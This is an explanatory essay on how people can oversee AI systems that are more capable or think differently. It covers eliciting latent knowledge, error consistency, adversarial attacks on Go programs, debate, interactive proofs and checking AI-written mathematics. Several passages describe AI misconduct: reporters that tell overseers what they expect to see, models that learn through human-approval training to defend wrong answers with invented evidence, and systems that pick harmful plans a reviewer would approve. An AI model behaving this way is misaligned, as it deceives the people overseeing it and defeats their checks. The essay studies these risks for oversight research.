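The two reporters give different answers only in the last situation, which people cannot label correctly because the false image fools them. On every example people can label with confidence, the reporters give the same answer and so have the same training error. Mistakes in the labels make training favour the human simulator. If people label 1,000 examples and get ten wrong, the simulator matches all 1,000 labels and the direct translator matches only 990.

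Better data has limited benefits. Christiano and colleagues consider having one person operate the vault, try to fool an observer, and then supply the labels, since the operator knows what really happened. Suppose that people could think of 100 weaknesses in the camera and the operator uses one that the observer overlooks. A reporter that imitates this observer gets the answer wrong, but one that imitates an observer thorough enough to check all 100 gets it right. That second reporter would still miss an attack based on physics that no person knows.

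AI assistants could teach people the missing physics, but perhaps not fast enough. Training a network to predict how proteins fold may take far less computing power than training one that can also explain why they fold that way. If so, the vault system's knowledge could stay ahead of what people can learn from assistants trained with the same amount of computing power.

Developers might instead favour the simpler reporter. The human simulator needs a model of a whole human reasoner, while the direct translator needs only a kind of dictionary between the predictor's concepts and human ones. The length of that dictionary depends on how much the two sets of concepts differ. If the predictor tracks what is at each point in space, the entry for "the diamond is in the room" is short, because the reporter only has to check the points inside the room. If the predictor works with atoms or fields,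 the entry may be very long. The model of a human reasoner stays the same size however the predictor works, so if the mismatch is large enough, developers who favour simplicity will select the wrong reporter, the human simulator.

The centre later offered prizes for new ideas. One approach was to reward reporters whose answers varied more, or responded more to changes in the predictor's internal state. According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a bad reporter could earn this reward by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick among the situations that a person would consider consistent with the video.

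These arguments describe the worst case. Christiano and colleagues reject a training method if they can describe any plausible system for which it fails, so they do not show how often training would produce a human simulator. They also thought an AI system's concepts were unlikely to differ from ours in a neat way, such as the system thinking in atoms while people think in solid objects. They worried more that its internal workings would be too messy for a person to recognise as concepts. They were unsure whether mismatched concepts made up half of the remaining difficulty or only a twentieth.

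The vault system plans better than its owners, but a system's concepts can differ from people's even when it is no more capable than they are. Suppose a program forecasts the camera image no better than an experienced guard, but uses patterns of voltage and reflected light that people have no names for. The guard would still have to translate those patterns into familiar terms to learn whether the program had detected a theft. Whether real systems work this way is an empirical question. Researchers cannot compare concepts directly, so much of the evidence comes from mistakes.

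### Do people and image classifiers make the same mistakes?

Two decision makers can be equally accurate and still go wrong on completely different cases. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced a measure called error consistency to detect this. Suppose that a person and an image classifier each get 75% of images right and their errors are unrelated. They will both be right on 56.25% of images and both wrong on 6.25%, so they agree in this sense 62.5% of the time by chance. Error consistency measures how far the observed agreement $c_{\text{obs}}$ exceeds the agreement expected by chance, $c_{\text{exp}}$:

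$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

A value of 0 means the two agree no more often than chance would predict, and a value of 1 means they fail on exactly the same images.

Geirhos and colleagues compared people with 16 convolutional neural networks, then the standard kind of image classifier. Ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose among 16 categories, such as dog, car or chair. Some images were line drawings, some were silhouettes, and others combined the outline of one object with the surface texture of another. These alterations made the task hard enough that both the people and the networks made mistakes. A fourth set contained ordinary photographs, for which the researchers had data from two people.

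On the images with mixed outlines and textures, the average consistency between two people was 0.331. Between people and ResNet-50, a widely used network, it was 0.068. CORnet-S, whose designers modelled it on the primate visual system, scored 0.066 with people but 0.711 with ResNet-50. AlexNet, a network from 2012, scored 0.080 with people, slightly above both newer networks. Networks that were more accurate on ordinary photographs made more human-like errors on silhouettes, but not on the mixed images or line drawings.

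The table uses the consistencies above to estimate roughly how useful each kind of reviewer would be, assuming that the reviewer and the decision maker under review are each right on 750 of 1,000 images.

| Who reviews whom | Error consistency | Errors the reviewer would also make | Errors the reviewer would get right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person reviews a person | 0.331 | 125 of 250 | 125 of 250 |
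| A person reviews a network | 0.068 | 75 of 250 | 175 of 250 |
| A network reviews a network | 0.711 | 196 of 250 | 54 of 250 |

A person who has time to check only 250 of the 1,000 images might choose the ones they find hardest. If these are the 250 images the person would get wrong, they include 75 of the network's errors, only slightly more than the 63 or so expected in a random sample. But a person who checks all 1,000 gets right 175 of the images the network gets wrong, compared with 125 of the images another person gets wrong.

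The networks in this experiment are now old. By 2021, later image models trained on more data had begun to make more human-like mistakes, according to a study by Geirhos and others cited in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025). Odd errors also don't necessarily make a system unusable. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, Carlsmith points out that tiny changes to an image that wouldn't fool a person can fool a classifier, but classifiers may still be reliable enough for practical use.

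### Do language models make the same mistakes as each other?

Developers increasingly ask one language model to check another's work. This works badly if both models have the same blind spots. Goel and colleagues tested for shared blind spots with a refined version of error consistency.

The original measure counts two wrong answers as agreement even when they are different wrong answers. Two models that always failed, each in its own way, would get a perfect score. The new measure, called CAPA, avoids this by looking at the probability each model gives to every option in a multiple-choice question. Observed agreement is the chance that the two models would pick the same option if each picked at random according to its own probabilities. For each question, this is

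$$\sum_{o} p_1(o)\, p_2(o)$$

where $p_1(o)$ and $p_2(o)$ are the probabilities the two models give to option $o$. Goel and colleagues average this over all the questions and then correct it for chance, using the same formula as before. The chance level assumes that a model spreads its wrong answers evenly over the wrong options.

They applied the measure to 130 language models on two broad tests of knowledge and reasoning. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions produced only slightly more similar mistakes, so difficulty does not explain much of the trend. The trend seemed to hold even for models with a different kind of network architecture.

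The similarity also biased models that acted as judges. Nine models marked 39 other models' written answers to questions from one of the tests, without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a much smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). Judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84, partly because more accurate models tended to be more similar to the judges. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

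Goel and colleagues compared models only with each other, so their results don't show whether models are converging on errors that people also make or on errors that people would never make. In the second case, an evaluator who used another model to look for strange mistakes would often miss them. The study was also limited to questions with fixed options and could not show that similarity itself caused the judges' bias.

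Differences between a supervisor and a student model can also help in training. Goel and colleagues ran weak-to-strong experiments like those of Burns and colleagues and found that the student gained more on tasks where its mistakes differed more from its supervisor's. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy. The student trained by the supervisor correctly answered 42.2% of the questions that the supervisor got right but a copy of the student trained on correct answers got wrong. This suggests that it learned something the stronger model had not already learned. All these models had fewer than 10 billion parameters, so the finding may not apply to people supervising much larger ones. If it does, a human evaluator who thinks differently from an AI system could teach it things that another AI system could not.

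### Blind spots in superhuman Go programs

Strong overall performance can hide extremely bad errors. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo, then a leading program for the board game Go. Their program won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It does not play Go well, but it won by luring KataGo into serious blunders. The method also worked against other superhuman Go programs without further training. Human experts learned the method and used it to beat superhuman programs consistently without a computer's help.

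Under the Elo formula, a 97% win rate would put the attacking program about 600 points above KataGo, but its general play does not support such a rating. A single rating cannot capture a weakness that only certain opponents know how to exploit, and an evaluator who saw only KataGo's rating or its ordinary games would have had little reason to suspect one. People could see the right move in the positions where KataGo failed, so the difficulty of spotting the weakness cannot have come from KataGo being too strong for them to follow. A human player of the same general strength would probably have seen the right move too.

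The weakness has been hard to remove. The original attack involved cyclic positions, in which stones form a loop. From December 2022, KataGo's developers started some of its practice games from such positions, at first 0.08% and later a few tenths of a percent. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) describes new attacks on the networks trained this way. One attack, which did not use loops, repeatedly got KataGo to give away two stones. It won 91% of games against the strongest network from the end of 2023 when KataGo did a limited amount of search before each move, but it worked less well when KataGo searched much more. A human expert could reproduce the attacks.

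Such faults are easier to find in Go than in most settings. The game has clear winners, the attackers could play as many games as they liked, and the program's developers knew exactly what kind of position to practise.

### Can people learn a machine's concepts?

Errors give only indirect evidence about concepts. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023; published in *PNAS* in 2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts inside AlphaZero and tried to teach them to people. AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that became far better at chess than any person by playing against itself. Older chess programs relied on human chess knowledge and beat people by calculating further ahead. AlphaZero was trained without human games, so it could have developed concepts of its own.

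The researchers treated a concept as a direction in the network's internal activity, represented by a list of numbers $v$. They looked for directions associated with plans that AlphaZero preferred, and used as few non-zero numbers as possible to keep each concept simple. In mathematical terms, they minimised

$$\|v\|_1 = \sum_i |v_i|$$

subject to conditions that tied the direction to the plan. They kept a concept only if it contained information missing from human games and if another AI program could learn it and use it to choose better moves. They then found chess positions that illustrated each remaining concept.

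Four of the world's top grandmasters tried to solve some of these positions, studied AlphaZero's moves, and then tried others. All four got better at finding AlphaZero's moves. In one example, most players would capture a pawn's square on the side of the board where most of the play is. AlphaZero retreats its queen and regroups its pieces on the other side, because it calculates that this is the only way to keep its advantage.

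The grandmasters' comments showed that they understood and appreciated the plans. Many of the new concepts combined familiar chess ideas in ways that break traditional rules of good play. The researchers suggest that people learn to consider only certain ideas in certain positions, while AlphaZero has no such habits. This difference is much milder than the one in the imaginary vault, where the human concepts might disappear altogether. Schut and colleagues also cite earlier work showing that AlphaZero had developed some human-like concepts without being taught any.

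However, their method could find only concepts with a simple mathematical form, and the filter removed any that another program could not learn. The study therefore shows that people can learn some of AlphaZero's unfamiliar concepts, but not how many. The pupils were also among the few people best prepared to learn them. In a field with no clear winners, it would be harder for someone overseeing an AI system to check whether they had learned a concept correctly.

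### Human concepts in models trained on human text

Unlike AlphaZero, language models first learn to predict enormous amounts of human writing. Carlsmith argues that this probably gives them human-like representations of ideas such as honesty and harmlessness before developers start to shape their behaviour. He contrasts this with evolution, which could not have made people care directly about spreading their genes, because for most of human history nobody had that concept. A developer who wants an honest model can at least refer to a concept that the model already represents.

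Studies of models' internal workings offer some support. Researchers often use a linear probe, a simple formula for detecting a concept from a network's internal activity. If the probe works on new examples, the network probably represents that concept in a fairly accessible way. Schut and colleagues cite studies that used such methods to recover complex concepts from networks in several fields. Carlsmith adds that some human concepts may reflect real patterns in the world that would be useful to any capable system. This could explain why a program trained without human games shares some of our chess concepts.

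The evidence is selective, as Carlsmith acknowledges, because a researcher who looks for human concepts will find those and miss the rest. Schut and colleagues complain that most work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI systems, tries to force machine knowledge into human categories. They also cite a finding that different sets of examples of the same concept can lead to inconsistent conclusions. In 2021, Christiano and colleagues saw some recognisable structures in large language models and many that they could not recognise. They thought models might become harder to understand as they surpassed human abilities.

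Learning human concepts does not make the direct translator more likely than the human simulator. Training on vast amounts of human writing teaches a model what "the diamond is in the room" means, which makes translation easier, but it also teaches the model a lot about what people believe when they see a diamond on a screen, which makes simulation easier. Training on human text is therefore a stronger reason to expect shared concepts than to expect truthful reports.

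Carlsmith observes that fairly basic training has made models behave in human-like and largely acceptable ways, even in situations somewhat unlike those they trained on. He thinks people who treat strange behaviour as evidence of alien minds should also count the many cases in which behaviour is not strange. He also thinks the behaviour of the whole system matters more than the tangled calculations inside it, and he warns against concluding too much from those calculations because human behaviour comes from tangled processes too.

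Even so, Carlsmith finds it plausible that fully understanding current models would reveal quite strange motives and strange behaviour in many realistic situations. Whether alien motives would be dangerous is a separate question, but he agrees that they make it harder for an evaluator to predict what a system will do in a new situation.

### How readable is models' written reasoning?

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. This gives evaluators some of what informed oversight requires, because they can see considerations that do not appear in the answer. In the example of the copied picture, the reasoning might mention the original.

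In 2026, much of this reasoning is still in ordinary language that a person can follow, which is part of what Leike meant by easy mode. Exceptions include transcripts of models' reasoning that Carlsmith describes, from research on scheming by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception. The transcripts gave him a "fairly creepy" impression of a strange mind, though he considers their interpretation an open question.

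Readable reasoning can also be incomplete. A model may compute important steps internally without writing them down, and the steps it does write may not be the ones that produced the answer. If developers reward reasoning that people find convincing, they encourage the model to write what a person would expect to read, just as the vault's owners might train a human simulator. Evaluators can partly test for this, for instance by planting a hint in a question and, when the hint changes the model's answer, checking whether the model mentions it. Such a test works only when the evaluator already knows what the reasoning should have mentioned.

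## Can people check work they could not have produced?

People can often recognise a good answer that they could not have found, which gives an evaluator some hope of overseeing a far more capable system. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives an extreme example. Finding two 1,000-digit primes from their product is practically impossible, but checking a proposed pair takes a split second. AI safety researchers disagree about how much important work is this much easier to check than to produce. Proofs come closest to this example, and real-world plans are probably furthest from it.

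### The dispute over checking and producing

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of superintelligence, argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that people could not check the outputs that matter most. He meant plans for an action decisive enough to stop anyone else from building a dangerous AI system. He reasoned that since people cannot do this unaided, a system that can must know something about the world that they do not, so they cannot work out everything its plan would do. He compared them to someone in the thirteenth century who sees the correct design for an air conditioner and still cannot tell why the air comes out cold.

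Paul Christiano disagreed in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), arguing from experience in research and development that checking work is much easier than producing it in almost every field. Reviewing a paper takes less work than writing one, and investigators often uncover a fraud with much less effort than went into it. He also doubts that safety depends on a single decisive act, since AI systems could contribute many smaller pieces of research that people can evaluate.

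John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, denies that checking work is generally easier than producing it. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, his best guess is that this is the main source of his disagreement with Christiano. He thinks people's intuitions about checking come from a biased sample, since mathematicians study many problems because the solutions are easy to check, and businesses outsource work when they can tell whether it is good. A buyer can see at once whether a chair holds their weight, but may take years to find out that it is bad for their back.

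People disagree partly about how good the checking has to be. Christiano thinks delegating work to AI requires only a meaningful chance of catching sabotage. Suppose reviewers catch a fifth of sabotage attempts. A system that makes ten attempts gets caught at least once 89% of the time, and its developers can then investigate it. But a system that makes only one attempt succeeds 80% of the time, and the damage may be irreversible.

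A capable system would also choose carefully which plans to submit. If a reviewer wrongly approves only one harmful plan in 10,000, a system that can consider a million harmful plans and predict the reviewer's verdicts can find about 100 that would be approved. A larger capability lead makes this worse even if the reviewer's error rate stays the same, because the system can search more plans.

### A proof, a program and a plan

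Christiano's view works best for proofs. A mathematician who would never have found a proof can follow it one step at a time, and if someone translates it into a formal language such as Lean, a computer can check the steps. Yudkowsky can accept this because he denies only that people could check a decisive output, and it is hard to think of a theorem whose proof would keep the world safe.

Programs are harder to check. Users can quickly see whether a program does something useful, but to know it is secure, they have to rule out harmful results for every possible input. Wentworth gives the example that anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no method can determine for every program whether it will stop. A programmer can stick to methods they understand, while a reviewer has to check whatever program they are given.

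In *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato prove a version of the common belief that finding true statements about a program is harder than checking statements that somebody else supplies. This is compatible with Wentworth's example, which seems to show the opposite, because Wentworth's producer chooses the program, while theirs has to find facts about it. Whether checking is easier than producing therefore depends on what the producer is free to choose.

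Christiano answers that a reviewer can refuse any program that is not obviously safe and ask for a clearer one. Wentworth objects that a dishonest author could make a faulty program look obviously safe. Christiano would have another AI system look for the fault, since people find it much easier to confirm a fault than to discover one. He had looked at entries from a contest in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and found the tricks fairly easy to recognise once someone had pointed them out. Leike also relies on the principle that faults are easier to confirm than to discover.

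Wentworth thinks this is weak evidence, because people would not notice the tricks that fooled them even after an explanation. Christiano has a good reply for security flaws. Even if people cannot follow the explanation of an attack, someone can show that it works by carrying it out. But no demonstration can show that a program has no flaws left, so an evaluator still depends on the AI reviewer to search thoroughly and report what it finds.

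Yudkowsky's argument is strongest for plans, which offer fewer such tests. If a system proposes to prevent the development of dangerous AI through treaties, inspections and changes to computer chips, reviewers can check the budget and the engineering, but the plan's success depends on how governments and companies respond over many years. The thirteenth-century reader could build the air conditioner and feel the cold air, whereas reviewers can try out parts of a plan on a small scale but some failures appear only at full scale, when it may be too late to correct them.

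Carlsmith makes a similar distinction in an essay on automating alignment research. He is fairly optimistic about empirical work, because people have a good record of evaluating ordinary science. He is more worried about conceptual research, which people evaluate mainly by thinking about it. Human experts already disagree about which existing conceptual work is good.

A checker who is as capable as the producer can always fall back on redoing the work. This is no longer possible when the producer is much more capable, so the checker needs another method that works against such a producer.

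### How a weak checker can catch a stronger liar

One such method is to ask questions whose answers a liar cannot prepare. Imagine a colour-blind woman with a red ball and a green ball that look identical to her. A friend claims that they are different. She holds one in each hand, puts them behind her back, and tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them. She then shows him the balls again and asks whether she swapped them. If he can see a difference, he is right every time. If the balls are identical, he can only guess, and his chance of being right in all of $n$ rounds is

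$$\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^n$$

A false claim has a 1 in 1,024 chance of surviving 10 rounds and about a 1 in a million chance of surviving 20. These odds are the same however much better the friend's eyesight is than hers.

But the test shows only that he can tell the balls apart. If both are red and one has a scratch that only he can see, he passes every round. The woman can check that the balls differ because she understands what "differ" means and can test it without seeing colour, but the test doesn't let her check that one of them is green. It also fails if he can see the swap in a mirror, so she has to keep at least one thing secret from him.

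Computer scientists generalised this kind of test in the 1980s. In an interactive proof, a verifier with limited computing power questions a prover with unlimited computing power. The verifier should accept true claims and almost always reject false ones. In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan, showed that this is possible for every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if the calculation would take longer than the age of the universe. A verifier who only reads a finished proof can handle problems in the class NP, which most computer scientists believe is smaller.

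A procedure called sum-check shows how the questioning works. Suppose the prover claims that a polynomial $g$ with 30 variables, each equal to 0 or 1, adds up to $C$ over every combination of values:

$$\sum_{x_1 \in \{0,1\}} \cdots \sum_{x_{30} \in \{0,1\}} g(x_1, \ldots, x_{30}) = C$$

The sum has more than a billion terms, too many for the verifier to add up. The procedure therefore removes one variable at a time:

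1. The prover sends a polynomial $s_1(x_1)$, which is supposed to give the sum over the other 29 variables for any value of $x_1$.
2. The verifier checks that $s_1(0) + s_1(1) = C$.
3. The verifier picks a random number $r_1$ and asks the prover to show that the sum over the other variables really is $s_1(r_1)$ when $x_1 = r_1$.
4. They repeat this for each remaining variable. At the end, the verifier calculates $g$ once, at the random numbers chosen along the way.

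If $C$ is wrong, the prover must send a false polynomial to pass the first check. Suppose that no variable appears in $g$ with a power higher than 3. The false polynomial and the correct one then agree at no more than three points. Both sides do their arithmetic modulo a prime close to a million, and the verifier picks one of the roughly million possible values at random. The chance that it misses the false claim in any one round is at most about three in a million. Otherwise the prover has to defend another false claim in the next round. Over 30 rounds, the chance that the verifier misses the error is at most about 90 in a million.

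The verifier can rely on this however much more capable the prover is, but both must agree on an exact formula for the question. Someone asking whether an AI system is safe has no such formula. An evaluator could check a long calculation perfectly and still be wrong about whether it answered the question they cared about.

### Debate in ordinary language

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a similar kind of questioning for people who judge claims in ordinary language, in which two AI systems debate each other. Suppose a claim rests on ten others, each of those on ten more, and so on through ten levels, so that the lowest level has ten billion statements. The judge never has to read them all, because an honest opponent can pick out a false claim at each level until the dispute comes down to one statement the judge can check.

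Irving and colleagues showed that with perfect debaters, a judge with limited computing power could in principle get correct answers to every problem in PSPACE. In a small experiment, an image classifier replaced the human judge and had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random and 88.9% when two opposed debaters chose them.

The debate proposal assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and that the debaters and the judge share enough language for the judge to understand the final statement. If the debaters' concepts don't match the judge's, the debaters can disagree about how to put a concept into human terms, and the judge may have no independent way to tell which translation is right. A debater could win with a true statement that the judge misunderstood.

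A lie can be easier to tell than to refute, even when everyone shares a language. Barnes and Christiano described the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, after trials in which people debated physics questions. A dishonest debater can give an argument with so many steps that neither side knows which of them is false, though at least one is. The honest debater may know from a different argument that the conclusion is wrong, but cannot show the judge where the mistake is. Objecting to the argument's length does not help, because the same objection would defeat correct long arguments.

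*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) offers a partial solution. A prover splits its claim into smaller claims, and an estimator gives the probability that each is true, without having to locate any mistake. The prover then challenges one estimate as too high or too low, and the debate continues about that smaller claim.

Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and the estimator thinks each has a 99.9% chance of being right. If mistakes in different steps are independent, the chance that all the steps are right is

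$$0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$$

The estimator can therefore reject the conclusion while giving each step a very high probability of being right. A prover that cannot identify the wrong step cannot confidently challenge any of those estimates.

The guarantee applies only to stable arguments, whose conclusions do not depend on tiny changes in the estimates. The argument above is not stable, because raising the estimates from 99.9% to 99.99% raises the chance that every step is right from 37% to 90%. An honest prover needs a stable argument, and nobody knows how many important truths have one. With a stable argument, an honest debater can win using about as much computation as its opponent. The method still needs a judge who understands the smallest claims, and an estimator who understands the prover's claims well enough to give them sensible probabilities.

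### Experiments with human judges

In the first debate experiments on difficult reading questions, Parrish and colleagues (2022) gave human judges short arguments for and against the possible answers. The arguments did not make the judges more accurate. Later experiments with longer exchanges were more successful.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had human judges answer questions about stories they could not read. Debaters who had read the story could quote from it. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate between two people, and 74% of the time after talking to one adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. The comparison with AI debaters suggested that more skilful debaters made judges more accurate, whereas more skilful advisers made them less accurate.

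*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used language models as debaters. Human judges reached 88% accuracy, compared with 60% without help. Judges found the truth more easily when the debaters were more persuasive. The researchers increased persuasiveness during the debate rather than through training, either by having the debaters write several versions of an argument and choosing the most convincing, or by having them revise a draft after criticism.

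In both experiments, the debaters' main advantage was that they could read the story. The judges could also see which quotations were genuine, so a debater could not invent evidence. This setup resembles informed oversight more than oversight of a system whose reasoning people cannot follow. Engels and colleagues used language models as judges and looked at larger leads in general ability. At those leads, Debate did better than their other three games but only slightly better than guessing.

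Debates may also help people judge claims they already have opinions about. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues (2025) tested people on claims about subjects such as COVID-19. Participants were up to about ten percentage points more accurate overall after two AI systems argued opposite sides than after one AI system gave advice.

Developers can also train a system to make its own work easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained a model only to get school mathematics problems right. Its solutions became harder to follow, and people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors when judging them. They then trained a small model to recognise correct solutions and rewarded a larger model for correct solutions that convinced the small one. They also trained a "sneaky"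 version of the larger model to write convincing wrong solutions, so that the small model learned to spot them.

As training went on, people became more accurate at judging the helpful model's solutions, although it had not been trained on their judgements, and less accurate at judging the sneaky model's. The helpful model also gained less accuracy than a model trained only to be correct, so developers who want the most accurate model have a reason to skip this kind of training.

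In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found that rewarding models for human approval can make their errors harder for people to catch. They gave people between three and ten minutes to judge answers. Training made the models better at convincing these evaluators but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points on reading questions and by 18.3 on programming problems. Without being told to deceive, some models learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and some wrote faulty programs that were harder to test.

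Kirchner and colleagues had the answers to the mathematics problems, so they could reward correctness as well as clarity, whereas Wen and colleagues rewarded what evaluators would approve of. On fuzzy tasks without known answers, developers may only be able to reward evaluators' approval.

The models in these experiments are now old, and AI has become much more persuasive. In a June 2026 preprint, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues from the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford report that AI out-persuaded champion debaters and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. An earlier study led by Hackenburg, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), found that the methods that did most to make models persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

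An evaluator who finds an AI system convincing therefore has little reason to conclude that it is right. This is a serious problem for oversight that relies on one adviser, but it is less clearly a problem for debate, where an equally persuasive opponent argues the other side. The 2026 experiments compared AI with human persuaders, so they do not show whether two superhuman persuaders would cancel each other out or confuse the judge further.

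### OpenAI's 722 mathematical manuscripts

Even in mathematics, where work should be easy to check, OpenAI overwhelmed mathematicians in October 2026 by releasing 722 manuscripts at once, grouped into 372 families of related results. An unreleased model had written most of the manuscripts. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from an evaluation with about 4,000 problems, and that the results took an average of about three hours' worth of ChatGPT Pro computing each.

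According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*, about 42% of the main results had a proof in Lean. For the others, readers had to rely on the written argument. In February, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) had already described research problems for which it was hard to establish correctness without expert review.

OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 mathematics manuscripts within a day of releasing them and revised 14 others. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of the three and a construction the other two depended on. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI said an internal audit found the problems, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos*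 (2026) credits outside experts.

The quick correction shows that people or their tools can find errors in work at this level, but not how many remain. According to Infobae, MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland told Scientific American that he expected most of the results to be right or fixable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also asked OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems its model had failed to solve. Without them, outsiders cannot tell how often the model fails or whether it usually detects its own failures.

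Specialists had time to examine only a small part of the collection. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). If a proper review takes one week, one specialist would need almost 14 years to review the remaining 719 manuscripts. More reviewers would shorten that time, but each manuscript needs someone who knows the subject.

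Some of the writing was also very hard to follow. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read a paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. When the writer asked a released version of ChatGPT about the high-profile results, it dismissed at least one as a hallucination. A less capable model can reject an argument because it fails to understand it, so this dismissal does not show that the proof was wrong.

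A Lean proof solves much of this problem because people can know that its steps are valid without following the argument. They still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means. For example, if a mistake in a definition leaves nothing that meets it, Lean will accept any claim about everything that meets it. Reading the statement and definitions is usually far less work than reading the proof, but it requires someone who understands both the mathematics and the formal language. AI systems now also do some of the translation into formal language. A November dispatch in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* covers how this ability is changing mathematics.

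OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for moving fluids, shows how translating a proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check it, can cause confusion. OpenAI said its model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge then found that the Lean proof did not match the written paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution. OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. Someone who trusted the paper because of the Lean proof would have been relying on a check of a different argument.

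Mathematicians also cannot learn why a result is true, or what to do with it, just from knowing that Lean has accepted its proof. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem by discussing it, teaching it and using it in other work. They doubted that formal proofs of programs could earn trust this way, because hardly anyone would want to read them. A check by a modern proof checker gives much stronger reason to believe a theorem than they expected, but people still need discussion to learn how to use the theorem.

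OpenAI has since asked outside experts to do some of this work. For its October result on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how hard certain problems are for computers, it released the model's output and recruited a group to explain it. The group includes the researchers who first proposed the hypothesis, according to Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*. OpenAI also gave a committee of five physicists a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics. Hindustan Times reports that the physicists want to be convinced the proof is correct before they release it.

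## Which obstacle is harder?

A large capability lead is probably the harder obstacle. If an AI system is no more capable than its evaluators, they can study its odd habits and recover from misjudging it. If it is far more capable, they may be unable to do either. Alienness still makes any lead harder to deal with, because most methods for checking a more capable system need a language that both sides share. At very high levels of ability the two obstacles may merge, since greater ability can bring concepts that people lack.

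### Five reasons why reviewers miss errors

Bowkis and colleagues list both obstacles in their account of automated alignment research, in which AI agents do a growing share of the work of making the next generation of agents safe. They argue that even if the agents don't sabotage the work, reviewers would find their errors harder to spot than those of human researchers, for five reasons. The last column of the table shows the results of the test using an imaginary human expert who matches the agents in speed, knowledge and reasoning.

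| Reason | Why reviewers miss the errors | Would the matching expert miss them too? |
|---|---|---|
| Optimisation pressure | Training for human approval removes the errors that people notice and leaves those they overlook. | Yes, if the training used the expert's own judgements. |
| Alien mistakes | Agents make errors that a human researcher would be unlikely to make, so nobody looks for them. | Yes, until the expert learned what to look for. |
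| More correlated research | Agents share training data and often the same network, so their studies may agree because they share a mistake. | Yes, unless the expert knew of the shared mistake. |
| Research volume | Agents produce so much work that reviewers have to hurry, and nobody sees how all the evidence fits together. | No. |
| Arguments people cannot evaluate | A method for making a superintelligence safe may rest on reasoning that no person can follow. | Not if the reasoning is only long or difficult, but perhaps if its concepts are alien. |

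By this test, the volume of research is a problem caused by the AI's capability lead, and alien mistakes are caused by its alienness. Correlated mistakes and optimisation pressure can arise without either. If a laboratory employed a hundred copies of one human scientist, their mistakes would be correlated too. If its funding depended on pleasing a single reviewer, the mistakes that survived would be the ones that reviewer overlooked.

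The examples that Bowkis and colleagues give of arguments that people cannot evaluate involve alien concepts, or rules of thumb that agents have picked up from vast amounts of data. Alien minds therefore seem to contribute to this problem, even though it looks like the clearest effect of a capability lead. Bowkis and colleagues also rate these arguments as a worse problem than alien mistakes. A reviewer may miss an alien mistake that would be easy to correct, but nobody can identify an error in an argument that people cannot follow.

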